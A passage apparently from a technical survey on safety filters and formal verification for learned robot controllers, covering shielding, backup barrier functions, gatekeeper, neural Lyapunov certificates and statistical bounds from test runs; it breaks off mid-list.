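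Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, builds the simplest filter on this fact. Every Δt seconds, the filter tests the candidate path with T_S = Δt. If the path is valid, the nominal controller runs until the next test. If not, the backup runs. A short induction proves that the system never fails:

- The system starts in Ω₀, which lies inside R.
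- Suppose the state is in R at one update. If the path is valid, the nominal controller takes the system to another state in R without entering F on the way. If the path is not valid, the backup runs and keeps the system in R.

Each test simulates only Δt + T_B seconds, but its conclusion holds indefinitely because the backup never leaves Ω₀ once it gets there, which the designer has to prove in advance. The backup's route to Ω₀ needs no such proof because the filter simulates it before relying on it, so Bastani allows a neural network to steer this part. The filter can also treat a test that runs out of time as failed, since the backup from the present state has already passed.

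Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. An upright pole falls at the slightest push, so Ω₀ was a region around upright in which a linear controller provably balances the pole. The learned nominal controller was safe in runs of 200 steps, the length it had trained on, but in runs of 1,000 steps almost none of the states it visited were safe. With shielding, every visited state was safe at both run lengths. When the backup consisted of the balancing controller alone, the cart barely moved because it could never leave Ω₀. The balancing proof used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, so it does not strictly cover the simulated cart.

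### Staying recoverable with smaller corrections

Shielding jumps between two controllers. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, use R as the safe set of a barrier function instead:

h_b(x) = min{ h₀ at the end of the backup path, lowest ℓ along the backup path }

Here ℓ is the safety margin and h₀ is nonnegative on Ω₀. Apart from the end condition, h_b is the value function from reachability analysis, computed for one fixed controller instead of the best one and with no disturbance. For the car under full braking, h_b equals the braking-curve barrier g − v²/10.

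Because the minimum in h_b can have kinks, the quadratic program imposes the barrier condition at every point of the simulated path. To find how the present input affects the margin at each later point, the filter also integrates a matrix describing how each later state depends on the present one.

This program always has a solution while the state is in R, even with actuator limits. If the machine applies the backup input, it follows the path that the filter has just simulated. The state predicted for each future moment stays the same, so the margins do not change and every condition along the path holds. The condition at the end point holds under a mild assumption about α. High-order barriers do not guarantee a solution, as the car with too little braking power showed. In practice, software checks a finite number of points along the path, so the designer must also bound the error between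 them.

The size of R depends on the backup. In a lane-keeping example, Chen and colleagues first obtained a set smaller than the one from reachability analysis but larger than one from a sum-of-squares search. After they made the backup steer more aggressively and brake to a stop, R became almost identical to the reachability result. R also nearly matched the reachability result in an example with two aircraft, where the backup was to turn away at the maximum rate, but only because the other aircraft held its course. They acknowledge that the method works poorly against a malicious disturbance.

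For the three-variable car in the lane-keeping test, reachability took 37.3 seconds to prepare and then 0.5 milliseconds per decision. The backup barrier needed no preparation but took 5 milliseconds per decision. For a quadrotor with 16 variables, neither reachability nor the sum-of-squares method was practical, while the backup barrier took about 33 milliseconds, fast enough for 30 decisions a second.

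### Searching for the latest safe switch

Shielding and backup barriers can both reject a nominal controller that would have stayed safe. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) call the cause "safety evaluation on backup", meaning that these filters check whether the backup would work if it took over almost immediately, not whether the nominal controller's own path is safe.

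Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a 10 m long junction in which it must not stop. The backup manoeuvre is to brake at 5 m/s², which stops the car in 10 m. If the car started braking less than 10 m before the junction, it would stop inside, so shielding stops it before it enters. The car then never crosses, because after a tenth of a second of acceleration, braking would again leave it inside the junction. Yet if the car held its speed for one second from 10 m away, it would reach the near edge and could then brake to a stop at the far edge.

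*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes a filter called gatekeeper, which finds this solution by searching over T_S. It tests switching times up to a horizon T_H and, in its original form, picks the latest valid one. It then commits to the resulting path and replaces it only with another valid path. The induction is now over paths instead of states. If the system starts with a valid path, it always has one to follow, and every valid path is safe for ever because it ends in Ω₀. At the junction, T_H must be at least one second, or gatekeeper stops at the line as shielding does.

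Gatekeeper's extra freedom lets the car pass through states outside R as it approaches the junction. If a lorry blocks the exit while the car is in one of these states, neither immediate braking nor the committed path is safe. Shielding would have kept the car out of these states. Gatekeeper's safety therefore depends on the accuracy of its forecast for the nominal part of the path.

Kim and colleagues compare the filters by the states in which each leaves the nominal input unchanged. They prove that gatekeeper does so in every state where shielding does, provided that 0 < Δt ≤ T_H, both filters use the same backup and validity test, and both run a fresh test at that moment. This follows because Δt is among the switching times that gatekeeper tries, and in this sense shielding is a special case of gatekeeper.

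The result for backup barriers is slightly weaker. Gatekeeper accepts every state in the interior, relative to R, of the region where the barrier filter is inactive. From such a state, the nominal controller can run for a short time without leaving R, and the backup works from the state it reaches. On the edge of the region, that short time may be zero. Even in the interior, it may be shorter than the spacing between the switching times that gatekeeper's software tries.

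Both theorems compare the filters' decisions in the same state. Different filters lead the machine to different states during a run, so the theorems alone do not show which filter intervenes less overall.

### A hallway and a highway

Kim and colleagues therefore ran simulations. In the first, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s. The only refuge was a pocket in the side wall, and the backup controller drove the robot there. In the second, a car with eight state variables followed a clear lane at 10 m/s while another vehicle moved in the adjacent lane. The backup manoeuvre was to change to an empty lane further over. The figures are averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

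| Scenario | Filter | Steps with nominal input unchanged | Reached goal | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup barrier | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Highway | Backup barrier | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway | Shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |

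With shielding or the backup barrier, the hallway robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and made no lasting progress. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, left when a later retreat had become valid, and reached the goal. On the highway, shielding and the backup barrier triggered lane changes although the car's own lane was clear.

Gatekeeper's search is slow in the hallway because it tries switching times one after another, starting with the latest. On the highway, the first attempt always succeeded. The attempts are independent, so they can run in parallel, which cut the mean time in the hallway to 1.30 milliseconds without changing the robot's behaviour.

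Both scenarios suit gatekeeper, because the safety of an immediate backup is a poor indicator of the safety of the nominal path. Panagou also co-developed gatekeeper. The hallway test used T_H = 10 s and T_B = 12 s, so the longest candidate path needs a 22-second forecast of the obstacle's movements. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out that a filter must compare each point of a backup path with where the obstacles will be at that moment. A robot among people rarely has such a forecast. Kim and colleagues also note that a short horizon or a coarse search grid makes gatekeeper behave much like shielding, and that a poor backup limits all three filters.

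### Several constraints and limited inputs

Testing whole paths makes it easy to add constraints. The filter only has to check that the path avoids every failure set, and the path stays within the actuator limits as long as π_nom and π_b do. A barrier program has to find a single input that satisfies all its inequalities at once, and such an input may not exist.

Agrawal and Panagou also show how to judge the quality of a candidate path. They assign a cost to any departure from the nominal trajectory over the next T_H seconds. The candidate path follows the nominal trajectory until the switch, so its whole cost arises afterwards. Since no safe trajectory can cost less than zero, this cost is an upper bound on how much better any alternative could be, and the filter can calculate it during operation. With the best possible backup and the best switching time, the candidate path solves the full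 trajectory optimisation problem, even though the filter searches only over the switching time at run time.

The gatekeeper test simulated three aircraft flying in formation among 24 zones they had to avoid. The aircraft could slow down by at most 20%, so they could not stop. Followers used the leader's path as Ω₀, since planning had already shown it to be safe, and the backup was a short route to that path. Gatekeeper produced no violations and needed 3.6 seconds of computing time for the whole flight. A barrier program took 9.5 seconds and a general trajectory optimiser 303 seconds, and both allowed violations. The barrier program also pushed the leader off its safe path because the path approached a zone faster than the barrier condition allowed.

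The comparison is somewhat unfair to barrier methods, because the functions in the program were not necessarily valid barriers under these input limits. The test also left out disturbances and collisions between the aircraft. Still, it shows that an optimiser without a stored fallback can leave a vehicle with no safe plan.

### Planning the backup instead of fixing it

The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, relies on optimisation but keeps such a fallback. At each step it chooses N future inputs:

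minimise ‖u₀ − u_nom‖ subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), u_i ∈ U, x_i ∉ F and x_N ∈ Ω₀

The first predicted state x₀ is the present state, and the machine applies only u₀. The remaining inputs form a backup plan computed for that state. For the same horizon and Ω₀, the filter can recover from every state that a fixed backup controller can, because that controller's inputs are one of the available plans. However, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem, which can be hard for nonlinear systems.

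The safety proof depends on recursive feasibility, which means that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. Suppose the current plan is u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}. After the system applies u₀, the inputs u₁ to u_{N−1} still lead it safely into Ω₀. Adding one input from a controller that keeps the system in Ω₀ gives a new plan of length N, so by induction a plan exists at every later step.

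The 2018 version has a slightly weaker requirement for the end set. A controller must avoid failure for ever once the machine reaches the set, but the machine may leave the set again. The last input of the new plan may then not exist, so the filter falls back on the old plan and shortens the horizon by one step at a time. If the filter finds no full-length plan before the horizon reaches zero, the machine is in the end set and that set's controller takes over.

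Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter with a learning algorithm that had to learn to swing up a simulated pendulum without overshooting the upright position by more than 5 degrees. The filter planned 20 steps ahead using a model updated after each attempt. The pendulum reached upright after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, without violating any limits, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same algorithm violated the limits.

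### Correcting early to correct less

A filter that plans ahead can still run into the problem seen earlier with the inverted pendulum, where small corrections led to larger ones later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* adds an estimate of future corrections to an ordinary barrier filter. A neural network W(x) predicts the total squared correction that will still be necessary from state x. The filter then prefers inputs that satisfy

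W(x_next) − W(x) + ‖u − u_nom‖² ≤ η

where η is a small tolerance. A correction now is worthwhile if it reduces the predicted later corrections by about as much. The filter may break this condition at a penalty, but it may never break the barrier condition. A bad prediction can therefore waste effort but cannot make the system unsafe.

The 50% saving mentioned earlier came from tests with a simulated drone flying past two spherical obstacles. The new filter took 3.3 milliseconds per step. A barrier filter that optimised 15 steps ahead saved 58% but took 25 milliseconds. In one run, the ordinary filter accepted the first nominal input, while the new filter corrected it slightly. Over the whole run, the new filter needed 57% less correction and stayed at least 0.22 m from the obstacles, compared with 0.06 m for the ordinary filter.

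Kim and colleagues count the states in which a filter stays inactive. That measure would underrate this filter, which sometimes corrects inputs that are already safe. The improvement is less certain with other controllers or obstacle arrangements, because the network learned the corrections for one nominal controller and one arrangement of obstacles, and the test flights used the same setup. The theory does not guarantee an improvement.

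### When the simulation is wrong

All these proofs require the machine to follow the simulated path. If the road is wet but the filter simulates braking on a dry one, a car can pass the test and still hit the obstacle, as in the earlier braking example, even though the filter worked as designed. The induction fails at the claim that the backup keeps the system in R.

The filters differ in what they do once the state has left R. Shielding continues to brake, which is still the best choice in this example. A backup barrier program may have no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that a predictive filter may find no plan, which leaves it with no safe input to return.

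When no plan meets all the constraints, the filter can relax them. It first finds the smallest total violation that any plan can achieve, then chooses the input closest to the nominal one without exceeding that violation. If the limits are stricter for later steps and the last step has a barrier function, this minimum shrinks until some plan meets all the constraints again. This guarantees a return to safety but cannot rule out a failure on the way, so the method suits temperature limits better than collision avoidance.

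Designers can also prepare for errors by leaving a margin that grows along the plan. In their 2018 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger reduce each limit i steps ahead by the fraction

ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ)

where ε reflects the size of the error in one step, and a ρ further below 1 means that feedback can remove deviations faster. With the pendulum's values, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the plan has to give up 2% of each limit after one step and 38% after 20. After 58 steps nothing would be left. A longer plan can recover from more states, but the growing margin eventually cancels this advantage.

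The researchers prove that for every ε, the filter tolerates some level of model error with the chosen probability. They give no practical formula for that level, so they set the margin with the help of random simulations. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead estimates unknown parameters during operation and tightens the backup barrier conditions by a bound on the remaining error.

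Even with a correct model of the machine, the old plan remains usable only if the space it relies on stays free. *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes that new information may relax the predicted constraints along the old plan but never tighten them. Gatekeeper can meet this condition in unmapped static terrain by planning only through confirmed free space. Among moving obstacles, the filter must allow from the start for every movement that a later forecast might include, and the larger that allowance, the fewer backup paths pass the test.

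## Proving properties of neural controllers and certificates

A safety filter checks a learned controller's proposals one at a time and does not analyse the controller itself. The alternative is to prove before deployment that the controller is safe on its own. After training, the controller π is a fixed function, so without disturbances the next state depends only on the present one:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))) = g(x(k))

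If g never takes the machine out of a failure-free set, the machine needs no filter or backup manoeuvre. Training alone does not establish this. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of each family of learning methods, and their entry for model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the dynamics, is "none intrinsic". A proof covers only one set of network weights, so retraining the controller requires a new proof.

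### The condition to prove

The usual certificate for a fixed controller is a Lyapunov function V(x), which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. It can prove that a system is safe, as well as that it settles at the target.

Take a box B of failure-free states around the target, and let S be the states in B where V(x) is below some level ρ. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, reduce the proof to a test that every x in B must pass:

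V(x) ≥ ρ, or both g(x) ∈ B and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

Here κ is a small positive number. For any x in S the second alternative must hold, so the next state is also in S, which makes S invariant. Since V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at each step, the machine also approaches the target. S is therefore a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the machine approaches the target.

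A neural barrier function h must satisfy the barrier condition wherever h ≥ 0 and be negative in every failure state. The machine does not have to settle anywhere. If the input enters the dynamics linearly and its limits form a box, the most favourable input is always at a corner of the box, so a verifier only has to check the corners.

Both proofs reduce to showing that an expression built from the networks and the dynamics has the required sign throughout a region. Testing a million points is not enough, because a violation can lie between them.

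### Training a controller with its certificate

In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller and a Lyapunov network together and used the solver dReal to look for violations of the Lyapunov conditions. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues found that the learned controller was not guaranteed to hold the system still at the target, so the claim that the system converges there does not follow. Their controller subtracts the network's output at the target, which fixes the input there to the correct value.

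Training both networks from random weights often fails. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, divide the work into three phases. The controller first learns to imitate a standard linear controller. The Lyapunov network then learns to fit that controller, and finally both train together. The main training loss is

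max{0, V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ}

which is zero wherever V falls by at least δ. Some of their network designs make V positive away from the target whatever the weights are, so only the decrease still needs a proof.

Random samples rarely hit the worst states. The training program therefore starts from random states, follows the gradient of V(g(x)) − V(x) uphill, and adds any violation it finds to the training data. When this search finds no more violations, a formal verifier checks the whole region, and any counterexample it finds also goes into the training data.

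Li and colleagues tested how much each part of their method contributes. The first stage samples both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and enlarges the training box as simulated runs travel further. On a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of this box, so uniform sampling would almost always have missed it. Training with counterexamples alone produced no controller that passed even a simulation test. With the first stage alone, every controller passed the simulation test but none passed the formal check. With both stages, every controller passed the formal check.

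Training can also target the verifier's bounds. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues point out that these bounds are differentiable, so an optimiser can raise the guaranteed worst case directly instead of relying on counterexamples. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this training produced a model that took a fifth of the time to verify.

### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Suppose a robot on a straight track must stay within 1 m of a marker, and its controller has two neurons:

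u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This network computes u = −x, so each step halves the distance to the marker and the robot is clearly safe. A verifier has to derive this from the layers.

The simplest method pushes intervals through the network:

- x lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
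- The input u then lies between −1 and 1.
- The next position lies between −1.5 and 1.5.

This range extends beyond 1 m, so the proof fails. The calculation treats x and u as independent, so it includes the case where x = 1 and u = 1, which never happens.

Splitting the interval at zero solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off, u lies between −1 and 0, and the next position lies between −0.5 and 1. By symmetry, the other half gives a next position between −1 and 0.5. Both ranges stay within 1 m, so a single split is enough to prove that the robot never leaves the interval.

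Linear bounds work here without any split. For a neuron whose input z can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number r, the verifier uses two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − ℓ)/(r − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1

For the robot, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Taking the lower line with α = 1 for the first neuron and the upper line for the second gives

x(k+1) ≤ x − 0.5x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.25x + 0.25

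This is never more than 0.5, and by symmetry the next position is never below −0.5. Both limits are exact. Keeping x in the formula tightens them because its effects partly cancel. In a larger network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes lines layer by layer until only the input remains. According to Li and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as one gradient.

### Splitting larger regions

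Most networks are too complicated to verify with one set of linear bounds. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then computes linear bounds once over the whole box. If neither step gives an answer, it uses branch and bound, which splits the box in two, bounds each half, and repeats this on every piece that remains undecided. It can split the longest side or the side along which the bound changes most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

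Smaller boxes help because fewer neurons can switch between on and off inside them, and the other nonlinear terms are closer to linear. For a product of two quantities that each range over ±r, the linear lower bound can be too low by r², so halving r cuts this error to a quarter. But halving every side of an n-dimensional box produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is 4 for two state variables, 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve.

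Products are common in continuous time because the rate of change of V is a sum with one term per state variable, and each term is the slope of V in that variable times the variable's velocity. Li and colleagues say their verifier has difficulty in higher dimensions because its bounds on these products are loose.

Splitting also cannot finish the proof at the target, where the decrease in V shrinks to zero. For the robot with V = |x|, plain intervals prove a decrease on a piece from a to b only if b < 1.5a. Twelve pieces on each side of the target cover distances from 1 m down to 1 cm, but no finite number reaches zero. Verifiers therefore usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. Li and colleagues leave out a small level set of V and prove that every run from the certified region enters it and stays there. This is enough for safety but does not prove that the machine comes to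 rest exactly at the target.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) checks V exactly instead of approximating it. A ReLU network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear in each, so the program lists the regions and checks them separately. Within a region, V is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that it is positive. The slope of V is also constant there, so only the dynamics are nonlinear. In an example with eight neurons, the program found 16 regions and returned counterexamples from ten of them. The example system is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so a search limited to polynomials would have failed.

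The researchers' program lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. They also prove that the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Better software can make typical cases faster, but some networks will probably always take too long.

### Why a certified region may be small

A small certified region can have three causes: the machine may really be safe only in a small region, the certificate may have the wrong shape, or the bounds may be too loose. The robot on the track shows how the limits of the machine differ from those of the bounds. Suppose an unknown push w moves it by up to W metres per step:

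x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k) + w(k), |w(k)| ≤ W

Without the push, the next position is at most 0.5 m from the marker, so the robot stays within 1 m exactly when W ≤ 0.5. Plain intervals on pieces of width s can only show that the unpushed position is at most 0.5 + 0.5s from the marker. They therefore certify less:

| Width of each piece (m) | Largest push certified (m per step) |
|---|---|
| 2 (no split) | None, even at W = 0 |
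| 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.125 | 0.4375 |

More splitting can bring the figure as close to 0.5 as the designer likes, but never above it, because a stronger push really can make the robot leave. With a different controller, u = −2x, the robot could withstand a push of 1 m if its motor can deliver the speed, but more computation cannot overcome the motor's limits.

A certificate has the wrong shape when its level sets do not match the true region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives an example in which a neural controller holds an iron ball at a set height. The certificate V decreases over a larger set than any of its level sets inside the chosen domain. The extra states may well be safe, but V cannot be used to prove it, because a run can start where V decreases and later reach a state where V does not decrease.

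Some network designs limit the shape of V's level sets from the start. One design that Ledesma Martin and Pauli use keeps V between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2, so the farthest boundary point of any level set is at most ν/μ times as far from the target as the nearest one. With ν/μ = 3, a level set cannot fill a region that extends ten times as far in one direction as in another. The designer can allow a larger ratio and retrain. If the problem is only that the checked box is too small, Ledesma Martin and Pauli extend it ring by ring without retraining, so that a larger level set can fit inside.

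A designer can often find what limits the certified region by examining states just outside it. If simulated runs from those states fail, the cause is the machine or its controller. If the runs succeed but the certificate function V rises along the way, the certificate is the problem. If no search finds a violation and the verifier still times out, the bounds are probably too loose. Extra computation can help improve a poor certificate by retraining it and tighten loose bounds by splitting, but it cannot enlarge the maximal safe set.

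### Results by system size

Li and colleagues trained controllers for nine systems, some with more than one torque limit, and the available evidence is weaker for the larger systems. The volumes below are averages over five training runs and can be compared only within the same system, because the units differ between systems.

| System | State variables | Volume of region | Evidence | Verification time |
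|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 57.6 | Proof | 3.9 seconds |
| Pendulum, high torque limit | 2 | 2,947 | Proof | 3.6 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 306 | Proof | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 6.6 million | Gradient search found no violation | No proof for the full region |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | Over a million simulated runs converged | No proof |

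Proving that the planar quadrotor never leaves a smaller set took 58 hours. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, longer searches often still found violations of the Lyapunov condition, so its Lyapunov function is not valid throughout the region, even though all the sampled runs converged.

On the two-variable systems, alpha-beta-CROWN was about 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. On the cart and pole, dReal gave no answer. The certified region there was about 330 times as large as the best earlier one. That ratio reflects more than the verifier, since each method also trained its own controller, and the earlier methods worked in discrete time and inside a fixed training box.

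Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, also train on counterexamples and verify with alpha-beta-CROWN. They certify robust performance under uncertainty in regions up to 78 times larger than those from a baseline they derived themselves using linear matrix inequalities. The ratio therefore shows how much conservatism the older type of analysis can add, but not how their method compares with other neural ones.

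Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verify neural barrier functions by bounding both the network and its slopes in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They divide the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and split any piece where the bounds neither prove nor disprove the barrier condition. On one test, a barrier with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 seconds to verify, compared with 635 seconds using dReal. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, while dReal timed out.

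The difficulty depends on more than network size. In another of their tests, a barrier with two layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes to check and required three million pieces. Most of the splitting happens where the barrier or its invariance condition is close to zero, so a certificate that holds by a wide margin takes much less computation to check than one that only just holds. All these tests ran on an ordinary graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory.

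Faster hardware has not removed the limit on the number of state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that branch and bound runs much faster on graphics processors, but that the computation required still grows rapidly as state variables are added.

### Barriers learned from recorded data

Some teams cannot write down the dynamics or safely collect new data, and have only recordings of safe and unsafe runs. A barrier network trained on such recordings can give high values, which indicate safety, to states that are not in the recordings. A filter that uses this network may then steer the machine towards those states.

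Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, make the network deliberately pessimistic about them. At each safe state in the data, the training program samples actions v at random, predicts the next state x′ᵥ for each with a learned model, and adds a penalty proportional to

τ ln Σᵥ exp(B(x′ᵥ)/τ)

where B is the barrier network. For a small τ, this expression is close to the largest of the predicted barrier values, so training pushes that value down hardest. With two sampled actions, predicted values of 1.0 and 0.2, and τ = 0.1, more than 99.9% of the pressure falls on the first. Other loss terms keep B positive at the safe states in the data and negative at the unsafe ones. States that appear in the recordings therefore keep their high values, while states that only unseen actions reach lose them.

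The penalty lowers the value of an unfamiliar state even if it is safe. This conservatism comes from missing data, so more computation on the same recordings cannot remove it. The method also depends on the learned model's predictions for unseen actions, where the model is least reliable.

In four simulated environments, including navigation from images and two walking or swimming robots with speed limits, the filters kept the system safe and close to familiar states better than the methods they were compared with, and had little effect on task performance. These results are empirical, and Tabbara and Sibai acknowledge that learned filters of this kind lack the theoretical guarantees of verified ones. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists as an open problem whether learned Lyapunov certificates remain valid under approximation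 and changes in the data.

### Barriers trained against an adversary

Another way to find weak points is to train an opponent. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, train a controller to keep the safety margin high and an adversary to choose disturbances that reduce it. A third network learns Q(x, u, d), the smallest margin that will occur if the machine applies input u under disturbance d now and both sides play as well as they can afterwards. The filter then picks the input closest to the nominal one that satisfies

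min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

V is the value function from reachability analysis, and β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r.

The researchers prove that with the exact Q and V, this filter keeps the system in the maximal safe set Ω*. The best fallback input achieves a worst-case Q equal to V(x), which is at least β(V(x)), so a permitted input always exists. After any permitted input, the value at the next state is at least β(V(x)), which is not negative, so the system stays in Ω*. Evaluating the condition does not require a formula for the dynamics, and training needs only a simulator.

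As with LEAP-CBF, the theorem does not extend to the learned networks that the filter uses in practice. The practical filter also replaces the minimum over d with the learned adversary's choice. A further result covers this replacement, but it assumes that the learned adversary is the best among nearby policies, and it holds only for disturbance policies close to the learned one, so a quite different disturbance could be worse.

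For a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright, the learned safe set nearly matched the maximal one computed on a grid. All 20 runs that started near its boundary stayed safe under disturbances computed to be the worst for that filter. But a hand-made barrier known to be invalid under the torque limits also passed all 20 of its runs, so this test could not distinguish a valid barrier from an invalid one.

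A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, under pushes of up to 50 newtons anywhere on its body. In 50 trials against a trained adversary, the robot stayed safe every time with the new filter, compared with 38% of the time with a filter that switches to the fallback at the last moment and 16% without a filter. Oh and colleagues attribute much of the difference to timing, because errors in the learned value matter more when a filter waits until the last moment. The improvement is large, but 50 safe trials are compatible with a failure rate of several per cent, and they involved only one adversary.

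### Disturbances outside the assumed set

A robust proof extends the check from states to pairs of states and disturbances. One version in the tutorial by Li and colleagues requires

V(x(k+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(k)) + ψ(w(k))

where ψ(w) limits how much a disturbance w can raise V. If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, a machine with V ≤ ρ stays there, because (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. The verifier has to split the box of disturbances as well as the box of states, so each disturbance variable adds a dimension.

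The robot on the track is provably safe for W = 0.5. If a worn motor delivers only 40% of the commanded speed, the next position is 0.8x instead of 0.5x. The difference is at most 0.3 m, which is within the limit, so the proof still applies.

Under a steady push of 0.6 m per step, the robot moves from the marker to 0.6 m, then 0.9 m, and leaves the permitted range on the third step, at 1.05 m. The proof is still correct, because it covers only pushes of up to 0.5 m per step.

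The verifier computes with f, π and D, so more splitting or exact arithmetic only makes its conclusion about them more precise. Whether the physical machine stays within D is a separate, empirical question. For the four-legged robot, D contains pushes on the body of up to 50 newtons, so even an exact solution would not cover a broken leg motor unless the failure had the same effect as one of those pushes. A single measured prediction error that is too large can refute the assumed D, but a record without such errors does not prove that the next error will be small enough.

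## Statistical guarantees from test runs

Li and colleagues had no proof for their twelve-variable quadrotor, but more than a million simulated runs all converged. These runs cannot rule out failures, but they limit how common failures can be. Calculating this limit requires only a way to run the controller and the machine, not a formula for either, so the method applies to systems of any size.

### Counting failures

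Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, with starting states and disturbances drawn from a fixed distribution. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. If p is ε or more, this chance is at most (1 − ε)^N. An engineer can therefore choose N so that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which means N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

If enough test runs finish without a failure, the failure rate is below ε with confidence 1 − β. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, 13,809 runs are enough.

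β is the maximum probability that a controller with a failure rate of ε or more passes the test. Increasing confidence by reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of runs needed, whereas reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 multiplies that number by ten. With β = 10⁻⁶, a million successful runs put an upper bound of about 14 in a million on the failure rate.

Hardware tests involve far fewer trials. After N trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence is roughly 3/N. *Physical AI* (2026) gives exact values of 13.9% for 20 trials and 5.8% for 50. The second bound also applies to the four-legged robot's 50 safe trials described earlier.

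If k of the N runs fail, the condition becomes

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. Allowing for one failure raises the requirement from 13,809 runs to about 16,700. The engineer has to fix N in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the stated confidence too high. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing two controllers that permits early stopping and needs up to 32% fewer trials.

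The runs must also be independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies this kind of bound to reinforcement learning, resets the simulator before every run and draws a new starting state and new noise. Trials on a real robot may share a set-up, an operator or a warm motor, so 50 such trials can contain much less information than 50 independent ones.

Finally, the failure rate is an average over the test distribution. If one test run in 100,000 is foggy, a car that always crashes in fog and never otherwise has an 87% chance of passing all 13,809 runs. The resulting claim that it fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 is true, but it doesn't help someone driving in fog. Hsu and colleagues connect this possibility with regulators' investigations of automated driving.

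### Shrinking a learned safe set until it passes

Counting the outcomes of test runs can also correct errors in a safe set learned by a neural network. DeepReach, a method for systems too large to solve on a grid, trains a network Ṽ to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality. The network also yields a controller, which steers towards higher values of Ṽ. Every state with Ṽ > 0 should be safe, but training errors can make Ṽ positive at states from which this controller fails.

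Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct this by claiming only the states where Ṽ exceeds a threshold δ. They start with δ so low that every state qualifies, then repeat three steps:

1. Draw N random states with Ṽ > δ.
2. Simulate the learned controller from each of them.
3. If any run fails, raise δ to the highest Ṽ among the failed starting states and draw again. If none fails, stop.

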